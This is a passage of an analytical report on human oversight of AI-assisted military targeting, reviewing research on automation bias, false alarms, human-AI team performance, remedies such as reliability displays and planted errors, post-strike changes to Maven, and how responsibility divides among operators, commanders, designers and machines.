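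In theory no threshold should exist, because any independent evidence that is better than chance improves the best possible combined judgment. But the improvement can be very small. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time could raise a person's accuracy from 77 percent to 79 percent at most, and one that is right 70 percent of the time could raise it to 82 percent. Someone who combines evidence imperfectly and has other work to do could easily lose two points if the aid's messages distract them. Roughly 70 percent may therefore be a reasonable minimum for busy operators, but a machine that passes it isn't necessarily good enough for targeting.

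### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable machines can affect people differently if one mostly raises false alarms and the other mostly misses targets. Psychologists distinguish between compliance (acting when the machine raises an alert) and reliance (relaxing when it is silent). False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to ignore alerts that are often wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, because an operator who can't assume that silence means there is no target has to keep searching the raw video.

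*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared two settings of an alarm that warned student pilots of nearby aircraft. The pilots also had to keep a moving cursor inside a rectangle, a task that stood in for flying. Each setting produced 20 errors in 80 cases. The neutral setting produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and the cautious one 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

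The pilots complied less with the cautious alarm, but they judged the conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can justify extra false alarms to avoid misses. This conclusion may not hold for targeting, because more than half of the aircraft in these tests were on a conflicting course. If only one object in 20 is a target, a setting that avoids most misses will produce far more false alarms than the pilots faced.

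Other experiments have found false alarms more harmful than misses, and which error does more harm may depend on the person. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had participants act as the gunner of a simulated tank while also handling a ground robot and radio messages. An aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses signalled the direction of hostile targets. False alarms did more harm to participants who reported good control of their attention, and misses did more harm to those who reported poor control, perhaps because they relied more on the aid to know where to look.

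A run of false alarms is most dangerous under management by exception, because operators could learn to ignore the notices that give them a chance to veto.

### Why steady accuracy reduces checking

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias as results of how people allocate attention. An operator usually has several tasks, so each check of the machine takes attention from something else. If the machine is nearly always right, most checks find no error, and the operator gradually moves attention to tasks where it seems more useful.

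Each check that finds no error gives the operator another reason to check less. An operator who checks less notices fewer errors, so the machine seems more accurate than it is, which further discourages checking. If an operator reviews one proposal a minute from a machine that is right 99 percent of the time, an error occurs every 100 minutes on average, and more than a third of 100-minute periods contain no errors.

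In an experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They noticed its failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Consistency therefore seems to matter as well as accuracy, since people have a reason to keep watching a machine that is visibly erratic.

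In one of Chen and Terrence's earlier experiments, a reliable gunner's aid improved participants' shooting and their performance on the other tasks. But participants noticed significantly fewer neutral targets, which the aid did not point out, evidently because they spent less time looking at the scene themselves. In a real battle, those targets could be civilians near the tank.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experienced professionals as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove them. This makes sense if the cause is competition for attention, because experienced operators have just as many tasks as beginners. They have also seen the machine succeed more often. People may look at the right information without taking it in, so a record of where an operator looked doesn't prove that the operator checked anything.

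Checking an accurate machine less often is sometimes justified. If each check takes 20 seconds and one proposal in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes about 33 minutes on average. A factory that sorts cheap parts might reasonably decide that this is too long. When an error could kill a family, half an hour is very little, and an operator who skips the checks is complacent even though the machine is almost always right.

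However, Griffiths and colleagues found that as trust in the software rose, people handled its failures better, so trust is not the same as inattention.

### Accuracy outside the test

Complacency is most dangerous when a machine's accuracy changes without the operator's knowledge. The analysts in Setter and colleagues' study adjusted their threshold to the reliability figure they were given, and the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested. An operator working in snow will trust the machine too much if its reliability figure comes from clear summer images.

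Armed forces publish few error rates from real operations, and the best-known public figures are several years old. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that recognised missiles well when the images resembled its training images. With a different sensor and viewing angle, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence remained around 90 percent. Early in 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the Maven software. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

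Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to what Maven can do now. The size of the drop is more informative, because an average of 60 percent would mislead an operator working in snow, and a newer system with a much higher average could have a similar weakness in conditions its designers didn't test. Ukraine's 70 percent figure for Avengers comes without details of the weather or the type of camouflage.

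### Are people and machines better together?

Several hundred experiments now compare people working with AI and people working without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

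The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Combining the two also reduced performance on average in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an operator does when classifying a vehicle.

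Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which people judged different kinds of material with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

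Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments understate how well people can perform. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The person and the AI together did somewhat better with this feedback, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but with explanations and no feedback it clearly did worse than the better of the two.

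Bartlett and McCarley's results support part of this argument. Their participants received feedback on every image but no explanations, and they still did worse than the aid. Berger and colleagues likewise found no benefit from feedback without explanations. However, none of the experiments they reanalysed varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain this finding. Targeting may also be hard to learn from experience, because an operator might not find out what was in a building until weeks later, if ever.

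More capable AI has not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, for which researchers had also tested the AI by itself. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human audits of their work were small, but the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

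These averages don't show that armies should remove the operator. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly concern decision support. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that the comparison with people alone is the useful one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Moreover, researchers know which of the two is better only after scoring the answers. By the figures for 2024, the soldier was better than the machine at judging tanks. With a newer machine, the software might be better on a clear day and the soldier better in snow, and the operator would have to recognise the change as it happened.

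Results in the 2026 analysis were also better where the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the mathematics of combining judges, because a person doing a different part is less likely to make the same errors as the software.

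## Which changes to oversight reduce errors?

People follow wrong recommendations for different reasons, so no single remedy will prevent every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three reasons. Operators may never open the information that would expose the error, they may see it and trust the machine anyway, or they may look at it without taking it in. For example, training can get an operator to open the drone video of a truck, but it won't help much if the operator sees hay on the truck and still believes the machine's label, "launcher".

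### Showing how reliable the machine is

The simplest remedy is to tell operators how often the machine is wrong. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises experiments for the Canadian military in which Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli tested this on combat identification. The aid imitated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but silence only means "unknown", since the other soldier could be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with broken equipment.

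Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted the aid and relied on it to an appropriate degree. The researchers defined "appropriate" by comparing each participant's willingness to fire with the best possible threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, that threshold is:

β = (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

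β is how strongly the visible evidence must favour "enemy" over "friend" before the soldier should fire. If 80 percent of the people marked "unknown" are enemies, the ratio of friends to enemies is 0.25. If shooting a friend is also 20 times worse than sparing an enemy, β is 0.25 × 20, or 5, so the evidence must favour "enemy" by five to one. A soldier who wrongly believes that only half of the unknowns are enemies would require the evidence to favour "enemy" by 20 to one, and would spare many of them.

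The third Canadian experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and its answer appeared together instead of in separate places, and such a display takes almost no time to read.

An operator who knows only a machine's average reliability can't tell from it whether the machine is right about a particular vehicle. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter gave some pilots a continually updated display of an aid's confidence as they dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. These pilots stalled less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and they were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

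In a later experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Adding a confidence level to each recommendation had no net effect on their results. When the stated confidence was low, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they took longer to decide.

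Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied people who used an automated aid to search sonar images for underwater mines. Participants who knew the aid's false-alarm rate kept a steadier threshold for calling an object a mine, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Reliability figures help people decide how much to trust a machine, but people still need evidence about the object to find the machine's errors.

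### Judging before seeing the answer

An operator who must classify a vehicle before the machine's label appears has to at least look at the vehicle, and any disagreement with the machine is then obvious. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not clearly make them more accurate, but it did not lengthen the task either.

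People who judge a target before seeing a machine's advice may still change their answer when the machine disagrees. In the two simulations of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants first decided whether they saw enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then gave them random feedback. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. They gave up correct first answers less readily than wrong ones, which offered some protection. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so bad advice to attack misled them less often than bad advice to hold fire. Because all participants judged first, the simulations can't show whether advice would have done more harm if it had come first.

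Independent looks could take much more time in targeting than they did for the radiologists. If each look takes 15 seconds, checking 1,000 vehicles takes more than four hours, and an operator with a ten-second veto window can't finish even one.

A compulsory pause is a weaker version of the same idea. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others in which one aid acted unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Participants with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than participants whose aid only made recommendations. The fixed wait may simply have given them time to check, and practice effects also make the result hard to interpret.

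### Practising with a machine that fails

People who have only seen a machine succeed have little reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. The system worked so well that he drove past motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to prevent this with training. In their 2008 experiment, 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the researchers only warned the others that this could happen. Those who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after training, 21 percent of all participants followed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, most people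 who made this error had not checked properly, and few people who had opened all the necessary information made the error.

In the version of the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, checking most diagnoses meant opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds, so a thorough check could add up to about 40 seconds per fault. The training itself adds no time per target, but it works by getting people to do these checks, which take time.

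A few failures during training may be enough, because Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more than a run of successes did. Too many could make operators reject good advice. The type of failure probably matters too. The Patriot crews of 2003 had never practised spotting false alarms, and practice on clear summer images might not help an operator much in snow. Participants in these experiments checked a machine's diagnosis rather than identifying targets, though the two tasks are fairly similar.

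### Planting errors

Airports keep testing screeners after training ends, using software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they noticed. Seeing threats more often should make screeners less likely to miss them. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

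An armed force could plant wrong labels in an operator's queue to estimate what share of them the operator catches, which commanders can't learn from approval rates. If it planted 50 and the operator rejected 40, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. At one planted label in every 50 proposals, collecting this sample would take 2,500 proposals and about 2 percent of the operator's time.

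The evidence for planting fake targets comes from baggage screening, where screeners who miss a planted gun get a message. Planting is more dangerous in targeting because an operator may approve a fake target, which must then never reach a weapon. Operators who suspect a test may also treat a real warning as an exercise. Both problems are easier to manage when planning strikes than during a live air defence battle.

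### Accountability and second reviewers

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. An earlier experiment by the same group found no benefit from imposing accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation.

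Accountability affects an operator's motivation, but the operator also needs time and evidence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Threatening the experts with consequences would not have given them more time. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

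Operators' decisions also depend on which errors they are held accountable for. If they answer only for launchers that escape, they have a reason to approve attacks. Holding them accountable for accuracy requires someone to find out afterwards what each target was.

A second reviewer catches fewer additional errors when both reviewers rely on the same faulty record. If each reviewer independently catches 80 percent of errors, two should catch 96 percent, though this takes nearly twice the working time. But suppose that 40 of 100 errors come from an outdated record that both reviewers use, so neither can detect them. If each reviewer still catches 80 percent of the other 60, the first catches 48 and the second about ten more, for a total of about 58 percent.

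Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt compared two-person crews with individuals in another flight simulation in 2000. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong directions. Olson also found that second pilots catch relatively few errors. In the 2000 experiment, a warning about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

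A second person may be more useful with a different job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for patterns across many cases. While an operator judges one truck at a time, a second person could compare a month of labels and discover that the software mistakes trucks for launchers whenever it snows. The discovery would come too late for the first truck but could prevent mistaken attacks on later ones.

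### Why explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy

Software can also give reasons for its output. It might outline the part of the image that led to the label "launcher", or list the features it used. Such reasons usually come from the same data and model as the label. If the software has mistaken drainpipes for launch tubes, it will outline the drainpipes, which gives an operator who can't tell the two apart in a blurred image a plausible reason to believe the wrong label.

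Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies on automation bias found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Highly technical or misleading explanations could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Romeo and Conti considered designs that get people to verify the output themselves more promising. Gaube and colleagues cite their work when warning that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm.

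Explanations can still help when people can check them. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, every participant worked with two versions of the aid. Both showed how the aid had weighed the vehicles' capabilities, but only one showed how it had calculated its recommendation. With that version, participants used the advice more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. Their trust also rose, this time with good reason. They could compare the aid's calculation with facts about fuel consumption and other capabilities, which an operator looking at a fuzzy outline can't do.

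Telling people that they trust a machine too much or too little may not help them use it more accurately. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), such feedback did not improve how accurately participants used the automation, and it did not add to the benefit of a more transparent aid. This fits the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations worked best when people also learned the correct answers.

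An explanation should direct a targeting operator to evidence they can check. For example, the note "Labelled from a 2016 record, with no image since" takes two seconds to read and lets the operator know to look for a more recent image. A paragraph arguing that the site is probably military takes longer to read, and could be worse than no explanation if it only restates the old record.

### Changing the role during a mission

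Moving an operator to a less automated role doesn't necessarily improve checking. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students one of three aids. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried out the repair once the student confirmed the plan. Automation bias appeared with all three, and the degree of automation did not affect it. However, students with the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to take over manually.

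Armed forces can also vary the amount of automated help within a mission. The simplest way is to let operators decide, as in Prabhala and Gallimore's experiment, where people could switch an aid off. This lets operators use what they know about their own workload, but an overloaded person may be too busy to change the setting or too confident to see the need.

In 2009 Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested a target recognition aid that switched itself on only when participants supervising drones and ground robots began to miss changes elsewhere on the display. These participants noticed more changes and had a lower workload than people whose aid was always on, who in turn did better than people with no aid. The study doesn't show that participants caught more of the aid's wrong labels.

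A computer that changes the operator's role can also introduce a new error, because the operator may miss the change. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown did not realise his order would let the batteries fire automatically. If a system switched from management by consent to management by exception whenever its operator was busy, the switch would come when the operator was least likely to notice it. A safer design would give more help with finding and sorting objects when workload rises, without changing the rule for firing.

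### Fewer checks when the machine is confident

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes varying the number of human checks from target to target. The proposal addresses the queue that would form if software found thousands of targets and analysts had to re-inspect all of them. The commander turns a knob to set a tolerance for risk. A controller combines that setting with the AI's confidence in each target and chooses maximum, moderate or minimum human involvement.

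With maximum involvement, people verify the output of every step. With minimum involvement, the AI completes every step before an officer reviews the result and decides whether to authorise the attack. The moderate setting works like the minimum one, except that a person must also inspect the classification or risk assessment if it misses a strict threshold. In all three settings, a human makes the last decision before firing.

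The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 is half "low" and half "moderate", and an AI confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The designer assigns each combination a value from 0 (minimum involvement) to 1 (maximum involvement). If the four values were 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their weighted average would be 0.5. Results below 0.25 lead to minimum involvement and results above 0.75 to maximum, so this target would get moderate involvement.

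The risk-tolerance setting makes the trade-off between speed and checking explicit. A commander supporting troops in a crowded city can demand more checks than one whose position is about to be overrun in open country. Lowrance and colleagues also suggest adding the likelihood of harming civilians or hitting friendly forces as an input. This seems essential, because the classifier's confidence that an object is a truck doesn't measure the danger to civilians nearby. If the only inputs were the commander's risk tolerance and the classifier's confidence, high values of both would produce the fewest checks in the city as well as in open country.

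The paper describes a design and leaves experiments for later, so the time saved and the effect on errors are unknown. Its argument for skipping checks relies heavily on the final officer, but at the minimum setting this officer reviews information that the AI prepared and no other person has verified.

### When the machine is confident and wrong

Allocating checks by confidence makes sense when confident answers are nearly always right. Suppose software labels 1,000 objects, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. In familiar conditions, 2 percent of the high-confidence labels and 30 percent of the low-confidence labels are wrong. In snow, the error rate for high-confidence labels rises to 20 percent. The table assumes that operators catch 80 percent of the errors in whatever they check.

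| Conditions | Wrong labels, high confidence | Wrong labels, low confidence | Errors left after checking the 100 low-confidence labels | Errors left after checking all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 18 | 30 | 24 | about 10 |
| Snow | 180 | 30 | 186 | 42 |

In familiar conditions, a tenth of the review work removes half of the errors, but in snow the same amount leaves 186 errors, almost all of which no human has checked. This danger is real, since an experimental Air Force program kept reporting confidence in its results when most of them were wrong.

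This is partly because of how classifiers produce the figure. Many end with a function called softmax, which, as Lowrance and colleagues explain, turns raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that behave like probabilities. The values add up to 1 across the categories the software knows. If those are "tank", "launcher" and "truck", the software has to divide the total among them even when the object is a combine harvester, and a slight resemblance to a launcher may be enough to give that label a high value. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are prone to mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter after training on exposed ones in summer. They recommend retraining with new examples and spot-checking the sensor data for targets that the AI missed.

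Operators could partly close the gap by also checking a random sample of the confident labels. A sample of 45 from the 900 would be expected to contain about one error in familiar conditions and nine in snow. Catching seven of those nine would correct few of the total errors, but it would warn the commander that the confidence figure was no longer reliable. The sample has to be random because the software could overlook the same errors when choosing which labels to check.

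Displays of confidence have the same weakness, since a fading symbol helps only if it fades when the machine is likely to be wrong.

### What Maven now checks

The strike on the school in Minab involved a wrong record, which a confidence score from an image classifier would not have exposed. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US military had changed Maven in response. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays that report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source information on civilian activity and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike.

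These changes could catch an error that other data contradicts, such as when a record describes a naval facility but a recent image shows a painted sports field. Some targeting experts had suggested a similar comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, provided the new information reached Maven.

The software couldn't catch an error on which every available source agrees. For example, if families moved into an empty barracks last week, maps and images may not show them. Several databases may also contain copies of the same old record, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. The software also can't judge whether the expected military advantage justifies the harm to civilians.

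Even when Maven flags a conflict, it can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. That restriction is sensible, because an automatic correction could also be wrong. But the old label stays in place until a person changes it, and an analyst using another program could still rely on it. People also have to act on the flags, and CNN reports that officials failed to do so before the strike.

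The number of false alerts will influence whether they do so now. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated records, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the other 990. Analysts would receive about 58 alerts, of which fewer than one in six would be correct. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take just under 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for checking every target. Using the software would be worthwhile if it finds nine in ten outdated records, but the military has not published its detection rate.

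### Ranking the remedies

The list below ranks remedies by how strong the evidence is that they reduce errors or improve checking, giving some extra weight to experiments that resemble targeting. It doesn't rank them by the size of the benefit, which few of the experiments can establish for a real command post.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence | Extra time per target | Tested on targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
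| 1 | Stating and displaying the machine's reliability | Better reliance in the Canadian experiments that Bryant summarises, but mixed results for case-by-case confidence | Almost none | Yes, in simulation |
| 2 | Training with machine failures | More thorough checking in a small controlled experiment | None for the training, up to a minute or so for the checks | No |
| 3 | Explanations that people can verify | More accurate use of advice in a simulated vehicle task, but often no gain elsewhere | Seconds, sometimes a net saving | Only on related military tasks |
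| 4 | Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors among students, no effect when imposed on pilots | Whatever the extra checks take | No |
| 5 | Planted errors | Good evidence that rarity causes misses, less on the remedy itself | About 2% at one in 50 | No |
| 6 | Help that adapts to the operator | Better attention and lower workload, but no proof of a higher catch rate | None, apart from the effort of switching | Yes, in simulation |
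| 7 | Judging before seeing the answer | More independence, but no clear gain in accuracy | One full identification | Yes, but without a comparison group |
| 8 | A second reviewer with the same evidence | No advantage for crews over individuals | Nearly double | No |
| Unranked | Checks set by AI confidence | None yet | Meant to save time | No |
| Unranked | Maven's re-review of intelligence | None published | 20 minutes per alert in the example above | In use |

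The order of the middle ranks is debatable. Planted errors would rank higher if an armed force published its results from using them, and they are the only remedy on the list that also measures whether the others work. Second reviewers rank low when they use the same screen and database as the first reviewer. A reviewer with a new satellite image would be a different remedy, and for a fixed target such as a building, probably a better one than most of those ranked above second reviewers.

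## Who is responsible for the final call under each role?

Ramos, the platoon leader who authorised fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan, immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility. He had the authority to give the order, but his snipers and machine-gun team had all reported enemy movement, and he would presumably have held fire if they had reported something else.

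"Responsibility" can mean at least three things. Formal authority belongs to whoever the rules allow to decide. Causal influence is the difference a person or machine makes to the outcome. Blame falls on whoever has to answer for the result. All three usually belong to a soldier who aims and fires a rifle, but they can be divided when software finds the target, an officer approves it and a commander wrote the rules months earlier.

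The table's entries for authority follow from the definitions of the roles. The entries for influence and blame describe what is likely and will vary from case to case.

| Role | Sense | Operator | Commander | Designer | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Authority | Makes and enters the decision | Sets the rules, may keep the decision | None over a particular target | None |
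| Decision support | Influence | High if the evidence is visible | Through rules and staffing | Through what the display includes | Chooses what people see |
| Decision support | Blame | High | For bad rules or orders | Low, since a person decided | None |
| Consent | Authority | Approves or refuses | Decides what needs approval | None over a particular target | Acts only after approval |
| Consent | Influence | Depends on the chance of a refusal | Through rules, deadlines and staffing | Through how easy it is to refuse | Prepares the whole proposal |
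| Consent | Blame | High, even if the approval was a formality | For the workload | Low to moderate | None |
| Exception | Authority | May veto | Chooses the mode, area and target types | None over a particular target | Acts unless vetoed |
| Exception | Influence | Low if the veto window is short | High | High, through criteria and thresholds | High |
| Exception | Blame | For failing to stop the attack | For switching the machine on | Moderate to high if the criteria were faulty | None |

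A designer can have a lot of influence over an attack without any authority over it. Years before Patriot mislabeled the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, engineers had written the broad classification criteria that contributed to the error.

### Measuring the operator's influence

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University proposed a measure of causal influence in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020). They ask how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who knew everything the machine had measured and recommended. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the person, so the person's responsibility is the remainder as a share of the whole:

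responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's information) ÷ H(outcome)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. An operator's responsibility is 0 percent if they accept every label from the machine, because anyone who knows the label then also knows the outcome, and 100 percent if they ignore the machine completely.

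Suppose that half of 1,000 objects are targets. Working alone, the operator would label 69 percent of the 1,000 objects correctly (a sensitivity of 1) and the machine 93 percent (a sensitivity of 3). Their errors are independent. For each object, the operator sees the machine's label, examines the object and makes the final call.

This machine is right 14 times for every time it is wrong. To get the best results, the operator should overrule it only when their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 14 to one. Someone who is right 69 percent of the time rarely has evidence that strong. An operator who follows this rule perfectly will change about two labels in 1,000, and nearly half of those changes will be mistakes.

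Half of the final labels are "target", so the total uncertainty about a label is 1 bit. Once the machine's label is known, the final label has only a 0.19 percent chance of differing from it, so 0.02 bits of uncertainty remain. The operator therefore has only 2 percent of the responsibility, despite making the final decision on every object.

| Operator right alone | Machine right alone | Labels the operator changes, per 1,000 | Operator's responsibility |
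|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 93% | about 2 | 2% |
| 84% | 84% | 118 | 52% |
| 93% | 69% | 301 | 88% |

If the operator in the middle row had time to check only a third of the labels, chosen at random, and had to accept the rest, their responsibility would fall from 52 to 24 percent.

The measure has odd consequences if we read it as a moral judgment. An operator who tosses a coin for every target scores 100 percent, because the machine's information doesn't help predict the outcome. An operator who studies every proposal for an hour and finds them all correct scores zero. The measure is also an average over many cases, so it doesn't describe the single case in which an operator spots an ambulance and saves the people inside. And the machine isn't morally responsible for the other 98 percent in the example, since designers and commanders decided what it would do.

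### How responsible do people feel?

In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), Douer and Meyer compared their measure with how people behaved and how responsible they felt. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of different quality and rated their own responsibility. The model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with their ratings, so people mostly had a fair idea of how much they contributed.

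The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a system that was much better at it. They relied on the system too little, and so took on more responsibility than was best for the results. An operator who feels a duty to contribute may make an accurate machine's results worse.

In a later experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), one participant worked with an automated aid while another watched. Both gave similar overall ratings of the first participant's responsibility. But those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the aid rather than to their own limitations, and the observers took too little account of the aid's capability. If investigators make the observers' mistake, they will blame operators for justifiably trusting an automated aid.

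### The nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a misleading indicator contributed to the operators' mistakes, and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors.

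The Patriot shootdowns only partly fit this pattern. An Army board blamed the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, but investigators cleared the crew that had fired on the Tornado. Case studies like Elish's show that operators sometimes take the blame, but not how often this happens.

People can also use a machine to avoid blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many doubted its reliability but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A targeting officer might likewise prefer to use a machine to avoid taking all the blame for an error.

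### Negligence and deference

How much blame an operator deserves depends partly on whether they considered evidence against the machine's output. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

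If software labels a truck a missile launcher, an operator who approves the attack without opening the available video shows weak automation bias. An operator who watches the video, sees a farmer unloading hay and still approves shows strong automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence, because the operator didn't take the care the situation demanded. They regard the strong form as deference, which means treating the machine's judgment as better than one's own simply because it comes from the machine. In their view, this interferes with the operator's autonomy and the duty to exercise human judgment.

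They accept that deference can be rational, for example when a machine is far more accurate than people at something people can't verify. The operator who should overrule the machine only twice in 1,000 objects is in a similar position. Deference becomes bias only when it exceeds what the machine's actual abilities justify.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others that bears on whether people follow a machine against their own assessment. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. However, the experts may have been unsure and sensibly relied on a good tool, and the difference between 29 and 38 is small enough to be chance.

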